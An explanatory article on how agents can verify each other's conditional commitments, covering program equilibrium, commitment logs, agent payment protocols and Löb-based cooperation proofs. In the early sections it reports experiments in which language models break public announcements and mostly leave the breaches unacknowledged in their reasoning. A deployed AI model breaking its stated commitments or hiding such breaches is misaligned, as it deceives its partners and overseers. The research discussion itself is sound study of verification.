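# Verifying cooperative commitments between agents without modelling each other's minds

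## What it takes for one agent to check another's promise

A commitment is a stated restriction on the future conduct of an agent, which can be a person, firm, state or computer program. An example is "I will cooperate if you do". Verifying a commitment means checking, before relying on it, that the agent will act as it said. Conditional commitments have long existed in commerce. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper in game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), mentions legal contracts, which each side undertakes to honour provided the other does, and clauses in which a seller promises to match any competitor's price. Price-matching clauses let rival sellers all hold to the monopoly price, which benefits the sellers and harms their customers, so "cooperation" is a technical term in this subject and does not imply approval.

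The prover is the agent that shows a claim about itself to be true, and the verifier is the agent that checks it. In most deals, each agent has to play both roles.

### Why a bare promise changes nothing

The standard model of the problem is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives it the following payoffs, with the row player's number first.

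| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, those payoffs are 0 and -1. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. Two players who each follow their own interest therefore get 0 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

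Suppose each player first says "I will cooperate", with no penalty for then defecting. Economists call this cheap talk. It doesn't change the payoffs, so a player still gains 1 by breaking the promise.

Believing an unconditional promise to cooperate gives the listener no reason to cooperate in return. If the listener thinks the speaker will cooperate with probability p, the listener expects 2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1 from cooperating and 3p from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of p. Even if the promise is unbreakable, so that p = 1, the listener gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. A useful commitment has to bind the speaker and also depend on what the listener does.

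Language models behave much as the table predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four one-shot dilemmas, including this one, and all six defected throughout. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added promises. It told each of nine models what that model and the other players had publicly announced in one of six games, then asked for its real move. On average, a model departed from its own announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, with individual models ranging from 29.4% to 68.2%.

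That average makes the models look worse than they were, because many of the departures hurt nobody. When a model could profit at the group's expense, it did so 38.4% of the time. The researchers also assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion experiment, addresses that last objection. In groups of five, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted, for ten rounds. GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 96.7% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15.3% of the time in a game that rewards the whole group according to the member who makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in that second game and broke 61.9% of its promises in a third. A model doesn't seem to have a general rate of honesty that a partner could look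 up. When a group mixed different models, some treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding, and the resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

These rates are specific to particular models and will become outdated, but the argument from the payoffs will still hold because it applies to any agent that cares about the numbers in the table.

One remedy is to change the payoffs with a contract that makes any player who defects pay the other an amount t. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 - t, compared with 2 for cooperating. Cooperating against a defector yields -1 + t, compared with 0 for defecting, since two defectors' payments cancel. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases if t is above 1. Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts of this kind, and mediators that players can let decide for them, restored cooperation better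 than repeated play or reputation did. But someone has to collect the payment. Without a court or trusted middleman, the verifier has to base its confidence on the other agent itself.

### Two different questions about an agent

A verifier can ask what an agent is like inside, meaning its beliefs, goals, code or weights (the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), or it can ask whether the agent will do one particular thing. A complete answer to the first question would also answer the second, so detailed modelling, which tries to predict an agent by reconstructing its internals, seems like the obvious approach.

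Modelling the whole agent may be the wrong way to check its promise. Reconstructing a large program takes far more work than checking one fact about it, and some code is too tangled for anyone to analyse efficiently. The agent may also hold secrets unrelated to the deal, which its owner will not want to publish. Modelling is also risky, because the agent's builder may have designed it to mislead or manipulate anyone who studies it closely.

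Reading an agent's private plans is also an inconsistent way to detect broken promises. In *When Agents Lie*, in the settings where models broke promises most often, the private plan already contained the breach in over 90% of cases, so a verifier with access to the plans would have caught nearly all of them. Yet for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game in which one player must make a sacrifice or everyone suffers, the figure was 4.5%. The plans are also text that the model generated, and need not reflect the computation that produces the move. When models broke a promise in the one-shot experiment, most of them usually did not acknowledge it in their reasoning, so a verifier who searched that reasoning for signs of bad faith would have missed most of the breaches.

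A check or a proof system is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It can still reject any number of true claims, so a verifier that rejects every agent is sound but useless.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a verifier can lose by trusting a false promise or by rejecting a genuine one. Suppose a partner says "I will cooperate if you do" and can tell whether the verifier is going to cooperate. Let q be the probability that the promise is genuine. If the verifier cooperates, its expected payoff is still 2q - (1 - q) = 3q - 1. If it defects, it gets 0, because a genuine partner will defect in return and a false one was going to defect anyway. It can no longer get 3 by defecting against a partner who cooperates. The verifier therefore does better on average by cooperating whenever q is above one third. Rejecting a genuine partner lowers its payoff by 2 (from 2 to 0), while trusting a false one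 lowers it by only 1 (from 0 to -1).

A slightly leaky check is worse than it may look on these numbers, because q can change. Once agents learn where a check leaks, the ones that mean to cheat will exploit the leak, and q will fall. A sound check has no leak to exploit, which is a good reason to start from soundness and then ask how many honest partners the check can be made to accept.

### Programs that read each other

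A partner could tell what the verifier is going to do, even when both move at once, by reading the verifier's program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave this idea its standard form. It starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions for a machine to carry out and a file that another program can read and compare.

In a program game, each player submits a program, p₁ or p₂, instead of a move. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs an action, so a₁ = p₁(p₂) and a₂ = p₂(p₁). The players then receive the payoffs that the original game assigns to (a₁, a₂). Every program must halt with an action, whatever it reads. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to open their disk space to public use, and each would like to use the other's space while keeping their own private.

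A program equilibrium is a pair of programs (p₁, p₂) from which neither player gains by switching alone. If U₁ is the first player's payoff, then U₁(p₁′, p₂) ≤ U₁(p₁, p₂) for every alternative program p₁′, and the same holds for the second player.

In the ordinary game, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting can count on the other player's move staying the same, but in the program game the other program reads the change and can respond to it. The verifier also reads the same text that will run, rather than a statement about a future act that the speaker may not perform.

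*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) extends the same description from software to human institutions, where one company can read another's bylaws before dealing with it.

### CliqueBot

The simplest program that cooperates in equilibrium is two lines long:

```
if the opponent's text is identical to mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with copies of itself. Tennenholtz used such a program for his first theorem, though J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had each described an equivalent one earlier. The program can compare another program's text with its own by quining, a standard trick that lets a program reconstruct its own source. Howard wrote a program in BASIC that did this, printing "Same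 Program" when he fed it a copy of itself and "Different Program" for anything else.

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each copy compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so each player gets 2. Now suppose one player considers switching programs while the other stays with CliqueBot.

| The switching player submits | CliqueBot's move | The other program's move | Payoff to the switching player |
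|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot (no switch) | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| A program that always defects | Defect | Defect | 0 |
| A program that always cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | -1 |
| CliqueBot with one extra space | Defect | Defect | 0 |

If one player switches to any other program, the two texts differ and CliqueBot defects. The switching player then gets at most 0, down from 2, whereas cheating in the ordinary game would have raised the payoff from 2 to 3. Neither player gains by switching alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even when the game is played only once.

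CliqueBot checks whether another program will cooperate with it by comparing the program's source code with its own, character by character. It doesn't model what the other program wants or believes. The test is sound because an exact copy of CliqueBot cooperates with CliqueBot.

The criterion is also extremely strict, as the last row of the table shows. In most programming languages, an extra space doesn't change how a program behaves, yet here it makes each player lose 2 even though both meant to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues point out that two CliqueBots in different encodings would defect against each other, and they compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Critch and colleagues report the judgement that the criterion is too fragile for practical use. That seems right, because two companies that build their agents separately will never produce identical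 files by accident.

One way to fix CliqueBot is to give it a list of acceptable texts, but then a person has to decide in advance which programs belong on the list, and CliqueBot still can't judge a newcomer. Another is to have it compare behaviour instead of text, and cooperate with any program that acts the same way it does. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) consider this in *Program equilibrium* and note that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike. Requiring less than full equivalence is more promising, and later researchers wrote programs that search only for a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

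A second limitation is that even with better checking, program equilibria need not be cooperative or fair. Two programs that always defect are still a program equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing programs alone. Many unequal bargains are equilibria too. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can deliver any payoffs the players could reach by some choice of (possibly random) moves, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold that player down to, which is 0 in this game.

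Suppose the first player always cooperates and the second does so half the time. The first then averages 0.5 and the second 2.5. Both could submit a program that plays its part if the two texts match and defects if they don't. Neither would gain by submitting a different program, since the other would then defect and leave the deviator with at most 0. Verification can therefore enforce a deal, but it doesn't affect whether the deal is fair or which of the many possible deals the players settle on.

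### Four tests for any method

CliqueBot is a toy, but the questions it raises apply to every way of checking a promise.

Verification methods differ in what they prove. CliqueBot's comparison establishes that the opponent is an exact copy, and cooperation follows from that. Other methods prove something weaker, perhaps only that an agent has cooperated up to now, or that a simplified model of it would cooperate. Most problems arise from the gap between what a method proves and what the verifier cares about.

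CliqueBot requires the most disclosure possible, because each side hands over its entire program. That may not matter for a short script, but it rules the method out for a company whose product is the program. Duclaux and colleagues note that outsiders can often query a deployed model without seeing its weights.

In the program game, each player has to trust that the program text it reads is the text that runs, and that somebody then carries out the action the program selects. Tennenholtz acknowledges that the shared computer works out which moves the programs choose, while the model assumes that the players execute them. Outside the model, some machine or institution has to ensure both. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the technical systems that agents would need to deal with one another, gives the example of an agent that promises a payment through a smart contract (a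 program that a blockchain runs) that its counterpart can inspect. The counterpart then has to trust the blockchain instead of the agent.

The prover is the most obvious party that could cheat, but often not the only one. The same survey describes a hypothetical agent whose developers have modified its weights so that it is certain to take the promised action. The agent's user could still shut it down before it acts. The promise would then fail even though the verifier had checked the agent correctly, because the user had made no promise.

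## Judging commitments by public conduct instead of private belief

CliqueBot can only check a partner whose whole program it can read. Most agents that trade with each other will never see each other's code, so they have only the record of what the other side has promised and done. In the 1990s, researchers designing common languages for software agents argued over whether a promise should get its meaning from that record or from the sender's state of mind.

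### Messages defined by what the sender believes

An agent communication language is a shared set of message types, such as "inform" and "request", that lets programs from different builders deal with each other. France Télécom developed one called Arcol in the early 1990s, and the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, drew heavily on it for its own standard. Both define a message by the sender's beliefs and intentions. El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues, in *Computational logics and verification techniques of multi-agent commitments*, give FIPA's condition for agent i to inform agent j of a fact φ:

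B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

Here B_i φ means that i believes φ, Bif_j φ means that j already has a definite view on whether φ is true, and Uif_j φ means that j is uncertain about it. So the sender must believe φ and must not think that the receiver already has any opinion about it.

This works for a program that answers one user's questions, which was Arcol's original purpose, but it works badly for trade. A seller who closes a negotiation with "so the price is $5" breaks Arcol's version of the rule, because the seller thinks the buyer already knows the price.

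In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh raised the more basic objection that the definition assumes agents can read each other's minds, so nobody can test whether an agent complies. If an agent sends the message "it is raining", a verifier has to find out whether the agent believes it. The verifier could search the code for a list named "beliefs" with the entry "raining", but most programs keep no such list, and two programs with identical lists can act differently because the rest of their code differs. Without some criterion for identifying beliefs, anyone can claim anything about what the agent believes. Singh argued in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that even someone who knew exactly how an agent worked could not determine its beliefs using the theories of the time.

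El Menshawy and colleagues describe a merchant who informs a customer that a shipment will arrive on Monday, but it doesn't arrive. The merchant may have been honest and unlucky, or lying, and under FIPA's definition only a lying merchant misused the message. The customer can't tell which happened without looking inside the merchant's systems.

Singh's side persuaded most researchers but did not change the standard. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011) presents the views of nine contributors, who disagreed about much else but agreed that FIPA's definitions don't suit open systems, where agents come from independent builders. FIPA had asked for alternatives in about 2001 but ratified the belief-based version a few years later.

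### Wooldridge's conformance problem

*Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) defines the task as determining whether a given program respects a language's defined semantics whenever it uses the language. It is trivial to check that messages have the right format, but checking FIPA's conditions was impossible because nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions, as FIPA defined them, to an arbitrary program.

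Wooldridge replaced belief with a kind of knowledge that any program has. A program's local state consists of the line it has reached and the values of its variables. The program "knows" φ if φ holds in every state of the whole system in which the program has its current local state. A program whose variable x equals 5 therefore "knows" that x equals 5, even if nothing in it resembles a belief.

The language also has two kinds of promise, which FIPA's lacked. An agent that sends commit(α, φ) guarantees to perform action α before condition φ becomes true. An agent that sends refrain(α, φ) guarantees not to perform α until φ becomes true. To respect the language, the agent must know, in the sense just defined, that it will act accordingly. Wooldridge's example is a program of eight lines:

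```
0: x := 5
1: if x = 5, go to 3
2: inform(x ≠ 5)
3: refrain(inform(x > 6), x = 7)
4: if x > 6, go to 7
5: x := x + 1
6: go to 4
7: inform(x > 6)
```

Line 2 would send a false message, but the program always skips it. On line 3 the program promises not to announce "x > 6" until x equals 7. The loop then raises x from 5 to 7 before the program reaches line 7 and makes the announcement. A verifier can prove all this from the program's text before it runs.

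Wooldridge's comment on this definition conflicts with its formula. He comments that an agent need never carry out a "commit" if φ never comes true. The formula is K_i ¬((¬do_i(α)) W φ), where K_i means "i knows" and W means "until, or else for ever", and it requires the agent to act whether or not φ comes true. If a seller promises "delivery before you cancel" and the buyer never cancels, the seller must deliver under the formula but not under Wooldridge's comment.

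The method requires the program's text. So does model checking of agent programs, which automates proofs of this kind, but Singh's alternative requires only the messages.

### Commitments as public facts

At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder had in mind. Singh proposed treating agents' messages the same way. An "inform" commits the sender to the truth of its content, and a "promise" commits the sender to bringing its content about. Both also commit the sender to being sincere, though Singh accepted that agents in an open system can't safely tell whether another agent is sincere.

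In a social commitment, a debtor owes a creditor a promised result if a condition holds. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues write this as C(x, y, r, u) in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, where x is the debtor, y the creditor, r the condition and u the result. "I will cooperate if you do" becomes C(x, y, y cooperates, x cooperates).

The debtor creates the commitment, usually by sending a message. It stays conditional while r is undecided, and expires if r can no longer come true. Once r comes true, the commitment is due (the technical word is "detached"). The debtor discharges the commitment by bringing about u, and violates it if r has come true and u can no longer do so. Cancelling a commitment that is already due is also a violation. The creditor can release the debtor at any time.

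Under these rules, two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can promise each other "I will cooperate if you do" and then both defect without either breaking its promise. Neither promise's condition is met, so both commitments expire. The record can show that a player broke this promise only if that player defected while the other cooperated.

### Tracing one sale

Suppose a seller offers a coat for $30, with delivery by Friday if the buyer pays by Tuesday.

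| Day | Event | Seller's commitment to deliver | Buyer's commitment to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Seller sends the quote | Conditional | None |
| Monday | Buyer accepts | Conditional | Due by Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Buyer pays $30 | Due by Friday | Discharged |
| Saturday | No delivery on record | Violated | Discharged |

Anyone who has the log and knows what the messages mean can work out the last row. They don't need to inspect the seller's software, which can stay secret, or ask whether the seller meant to deliver. The verdict is the same for a fraud as for an honest seller whose van broke down. Ignoring intent makes the verdict easy to reach, but less useful for predicting what the seller will do next time.

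The log can show whether a commitment was kept only if it records the relevant events, and it may not record a physical event such as a delivery. In a case that Baldoni and colleagues discuss, a courier hands the goods to the client while the shopkeeper is elsewhere. The client knows that the shopkeeper has kept the commitment, but the shopkeeper doesn't, and couldn't refute a client who denied receiving anything. Baldoni and colleagues propose treating the courier's tracking update as a commitment too. The courier is responsible for the truth of "delivered", and the client and shopkeeper agree in advance to accept the courier's statement as proof, which means both have to trust the courier.

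Messages can also cross. If the seller withdraws the quote while the payment is on its way, delivery is due according to the buyer's log but not the seller's. Chopra and colleagues point out that this can happen even in a simple purchase, because each agent works from its own observations. Both logs are accurate, so the parties need to agree beforehand on a rule for which message takes priority.

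### Giving the debtor a reason to perform

The buyer paid on Tuesday, when nothing in the log showed that the coat would come, and the breach could be identified from the log on Saturday. Singh acknowledged that an agent may break any commitment. Frank Dignum, one of the contributors to *Research Directions*, objected that replacing beliefs with commitments merely moves the problem, because an agent's commitments don't determine its behaviour unless some institution makes them do so. Dignum's objection seems correct. A verifier can use a public record to establish what an agent owes, but needs a further reason to expect the agent to fulfil its commitment.

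A penalty is one such reason. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a payment t from a defector to the other player had to be above 1 to make cooperation the better choice, if the defector was certain to pay. If the victim can prove a breach only with probability d, the expected payment falls to dt, so t has to be above 1/d. For example, if the victim can prove one breach in ten, the penalty has to be above 10. The money also has to go to the victim. If a court keeps it, a player who expects the other to defect still does better by defecting.

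The parties can raise d by arranging in advance for the right evidence to exist. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, model a principal who pays an agent for an action and designs the evidence. Each action x produces a set of evidence E(x). The agent is presumed innocent, and the principal can prove that the agent didn't do the promised y only if E(x) contains something that y could not have produced. A recorded weight might prove that a coat was missing from a delivery, but a tracking entry marked "delivered" can't, because it would appear whether the box held a coat or a brick.

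Evidence costs money before the event (foreseeing cases, drafting terms) and after it (observing and proving what happened). Corrao and colleagues find that if there is any cost before the event, however small, the best contract is coarse, meaning that it separates a continuous range of possible actions into finitely many classes. The best contract distinguishes a full continuum of actions if the only costs come after the event, even if they are large. The reason is that when a contract already draws fine distinctions, with gaps of width w between them, adding another brings a gain of order w³ and a drafting cost of order w², so the cost exceeds the gain when the gaps are small enough. This may be why billion-dollar contracts still contain phrases like "best efforts". Automatic logging mostly cuts the later costs, so software agents' promises will probably stay coarse too.

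Reputation may hold agents to their commitments where no court will collect a penalty. Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, simulated 100 players who meet in random pairs for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the partner gains b. Before playing, the two can publicly commit to cooperate, and each loses c by committing. Everyone judges players only by what they do under such a commitment. In some earlier models, by contrast, observers judged a defection by what they thought of the victim, so they could disagree about who deserved a bad reputation.

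The simulations began with a population in which nobody committed or cooperated. When observers misread 1% of actions, cooperation rose above 70% in almost every setting where the gain from mutual cooperation (b - 1) exceeded the cost of the arrangement (c).

Cheats, who commit and then defect, still survived. In a mostly honest population, players who commit with anybody do slightly better than players who check reputations, because a checker sometimes turns away an honest partner by mistake. As the trusting players multiply, cheats spread by exploiting them. Cooperation fell somewhat when b was very high, because trusting players were then more common.

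Judging commitments is harder in real markets than in this model, which assumes that no player can come back under a new name and that everyone knows for certain who has committed. Reputation also predicts conduct only if an agent behaves consistently from one deal to the next. The language models that Shi and colleagues tested did not, so a good record in small sales may be weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a large one.

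### Promises that an onlooker can check

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study "ex post verifiable" commitments, which other players or an outside observer can check by watching the game. An observer can check "I will not send my navy" this way, but not "I will bargain in good faith." They think that any outside enforcement, whether by courts or by reputation, comes close to requiring this property.

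In the main example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can press its claim by sending its navy or making a diplomatic announcement. Each hopes to be the only one to send a navy, so they can't agree on a single outcome, but they can agree on a procedure. Each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The pair of choices determines a lottery over real moves that both have promised to carry out.

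| What the countries choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Average payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One navy, one announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both navy | -10, -10 | -4, -4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the strategic problem is the same except for its scale, and the countries have no reason to choose differently. Whatever they would have done, neither ends up worse off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. (Their own table has -5.5 for two navies, which doesn't fit the formula. An even chance of war or joint control gives -4, which does.)

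Observers can see each government's moves, and a public or cryptographic coin toss lets them check the lottery, so they don't need to know how either government makes decisions. In an earlier scheme, each side sent a representative with altered goals, which reassures the other side only if that side can see how the representative decides.

A country will still keep the promise only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain. Some of the lotteries can require a country to announce a claim to the whole seaway while its rival sends a navy to do the same, for a payoff of -1. If the country claimed only the disputed part instead, it would get 10, because international outrage would then be directed only at the rival. The penalty would therefore have to be worth more than 11.

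### What agent protocols recorded in 2026

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. Agents using A2A work together without exposing their memory or logic (*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model*, 2026), which is what Singh wanted. But the protocols' designers also gave up on formal meaning. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) notes that a language model interprets agents' published descriptions of their abilities, and that neither protocol has built-in support for accountability.

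*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares the specifications of five protocols. Neither MCP nor A2A defines a tamper-evident log. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol has typed messages for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering, but its message histories aren't tamper-evident either. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, keeps tamper-evident records, including a registry of feedback scores. These scores can support a reputation, but they don't record who owed what to whom. A2A now has signed descriptions of agents to prevent impersonation, but *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no existing work that verifies whether negotiations over A2A are strategically sound.

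Shopping protocols come closer. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the contents of the checkout, the buyer's side signs an authorisation tied to exactly those contents, and both the merchant and the payment processor return receipts. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of the Google-led Universal Commerce Protocol, puts these authorisations in a standard format so that someone can verify them months later. In the coat example, these records would be good evidence of the offer, the acceptance and the payment.

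The evidence about delivery is weaker. UCP's *Order Capability* has "expectations", which it describes as promises to the buyer, and an append-only log of shipping events. But the business can adjust the expectations after the sale, and each response gives only the order's current state, so a seller that missed a Friday delivery could change the promised date to the following Wednesday. An item's status can be "processing", "partial", "fulfilled" or "removed", none of which records a broken promise. The buyer's agent could save the original promise, or ask for the delivery date to be included in the signed checkout, whose contents AP2 leaves open. Someone else would still have to judge whether the seller broke the promise, because AP2 doesn't cover how to resolve disputes.

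*Strabo*, by Christie, Singh and Chopra, rewrites UCP's checkout in a formal protocol language, and the agents built for it worked with Google's sample merchant. The work exposed an unstated assumption in UCP that a buyer's agent waits for each reply before sending its next request. If a delayed change to an order arrives after the instruction to complete it, the merchant may process an order the buyer didn't intend. In the formal version, nobody can change a value once it is set within a transaction. UCP's delivery promises lack this protection, and the formal version doesn't add it because it covers only the checkout.

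## Proving from source code that an agent will cooperate

A log of messages can show that an agent broke its promise, but only after the breach. If two agents can read each other's source code, each can try to prove what the other will do before either moves. CliqueBot does this crudely, by cooperating only with exact copies of itself. A better program would cooperate with any opponent whose cooperation follows from its code, however that code is written.

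### DupocBot and FairBot

Barasz and colleagues described an idealised program of this kind, FairBot. It cooperates if there is a proof, of any length, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No real program can search infinitely many proofs, so Critch and colleagues studied a version with a limit. They named it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot(k), where k is the length of the longest proof it considers:

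```
DupocBot(k), after reading the opponent's source code:
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows that
       the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k): cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Each line of a formal proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a short program can check the proof. The axioms are usually those of Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers. PA can prove facts about programs because a program's text and each step of its run can be encoded as numbers.

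Whether DupocBot cooperates can depend on the limit k. CooperateBot, for example, ignores its input and always cooperates, but no proof of that fits in ten symbols, so DupocBot(10) defects against it. With a large enough k, DupocBot finds a proof and cooperates. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be ample in any reasonable proof language to prove the equally simple fact that a program always defects.

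If its proof system is sound, DupocBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. A sound system proves only true statements, so the opponent does cooperate. The argument works for every k and every opponent, including one built to cheat, so DupocBot doesn't need to know what its opponent wants.

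### Two DupocBots

The outcome is much less obvious when DupocBot meets another DupocBot. Each will cooperate only if it finds a proof that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Most people expect defection, because a proof of cooperation would apparently have to show that the other program finds a proof that the first program finds a proof, and so on forever, which can't fit into k symbols. Critch and colleagues report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted that the search would end without a proof and the program would defect.

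Both programs cooperate for every large enough k. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this for the unlimited version, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

The notation □P means "P is provable", so □P → P means "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove □P → P for some particular P, it can also prove P.

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove □P → P only if it can prove P, even though anyone who trusts the system would accept □P → P for every P. If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that the system is consistent. A system that could prove this would also prove the contradiction, so a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

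The proof relies on three properties of systems like PA. If the system proves P, it also proves □P (necessitation). It proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), meaning that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is the conclusion (distribution). It also proves □P → □□P, meaning that whatever is provable is provably provable (internal necessitation).

It also needs a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P". Ψ refers to itself using a trick much like the one CliqueBot uses to reconstruct its own text. If P stands for "both agents cooperate", Ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, both agents cooperate".

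| Line | The system proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ → (□Ψ → P) | Definition of Ψ |
| 2 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P) | Line 1, necessitation, distribution |
| 3 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P) | Line 2, distribution |
| 4 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | Internal necessitation |
| 5 | □Ψ → □P | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □P → P | The assumption of the theorem |
| 7 | □Ψ → P | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Ψ | Line 7, definition of Ψ |
| 9 | □Ψ | Line 8, necessitation |
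| 10 | P | Lines 7 and 9 |

Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots that different people might have written. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so anyone who reads the code can derive the first line below.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B and □B → A | The two programs' code |
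| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem |

The proof avoids an endless regress because it doesn't trace what one program works out about the other's reasoning. It uses only the sentence Ψ and the fact that each program cooperates once it has a proof.

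Two DupocBots with a large enough k also form a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2 and could get more only by defecting while the other cooperates, but DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use the same argument. Two organisations would first adopt a policy of cooperating whenever they know the other will, then inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a non-binding paper predicting that both will cooperate. Each can see that the other will read and believe the paper, so both cooperate as predicted. Nearly all of the work is in adopting the policy and inspecting the other side closely enough to be sure it has done the same, and people are harder to inspect than a short program.

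### When proofs have a maximum length

Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, so it does not account for DupocBot(k)'s limit on proof length. In 2019, Andrew Critch published a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length. Let □ₖP mean "P has a proof of at most k symbols", and let P[k] be a statement about the number k. If the system proves that □ₖP[k] → P[k] for all k above some threshold, then there is a second threshold above which P[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

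P[k] is the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". If a proof of P[k] fits within k symbols, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates. So □ₖP[k] → P[k] holds, and the system can prove this implication from the code. The theorem then implies that the proof DupocBot searches for exists.

Every line of Löb's argument now counts toward the proof's length, but the argument still fits within k symbols when k is large enough. A general proof covering all large k has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds little because writing k takes only about log k digits.

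Internal necessitation is the most demanding step, since the system must verify its own proofs without making the argument too long. Critch and colleagues assumed that verifying a proof inside the system takes a second proof whose length is at most a constant multiple of the first. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for a specific proof system, where the second proof's length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in the length of the first. This bound is good enough because the argument uses the step only on proofs far shorter than k.

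Neither paper calculates how large k has to be. The theorem guarantees that DupocBots with a big enough limit will cooperate, but an engineer building one would not know what limit to set.

The result still holds with some randomness. Critch and colleagues define a variant that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. When two of these agents meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q - 1. For q = 0.9, that is at least 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

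### Payor's lemma

Critch and colleagues say the proof of Löb's theorem is unsatisfying because Ψ is hard to connect with anything the agents do, and they ask whether a proof could avoid it. James Payor found a related result, Payor's lemma, that doesn't need Ψ: if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it also proves x.

| Line | The system proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | True in ordinary logic |
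| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1, necessitation, distribution |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | The assumption of the lemma |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Line 4, necessitation |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 |

The lemma needs neither internal necessitation, □P → □□P, nor the self-referential sentence. So instead of provability, □ could stand for a kind of belief in which an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it, as long as the other two rules hold.

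However, the lemma needs a stronger assumption, □(□x → x) → x. DupocBot's code directly gives only □x → x, so the agents need different programs. Let x be "both agents cooperate", and let each agent cooperate if it can prove □x → x, that is, "if our cooperation is provable, then we cooperate". Two such agents satisfy the assumption, because a proof of □x → x makes both of them cooperate. By the lemma, x is then provable, so both agents cooperate.

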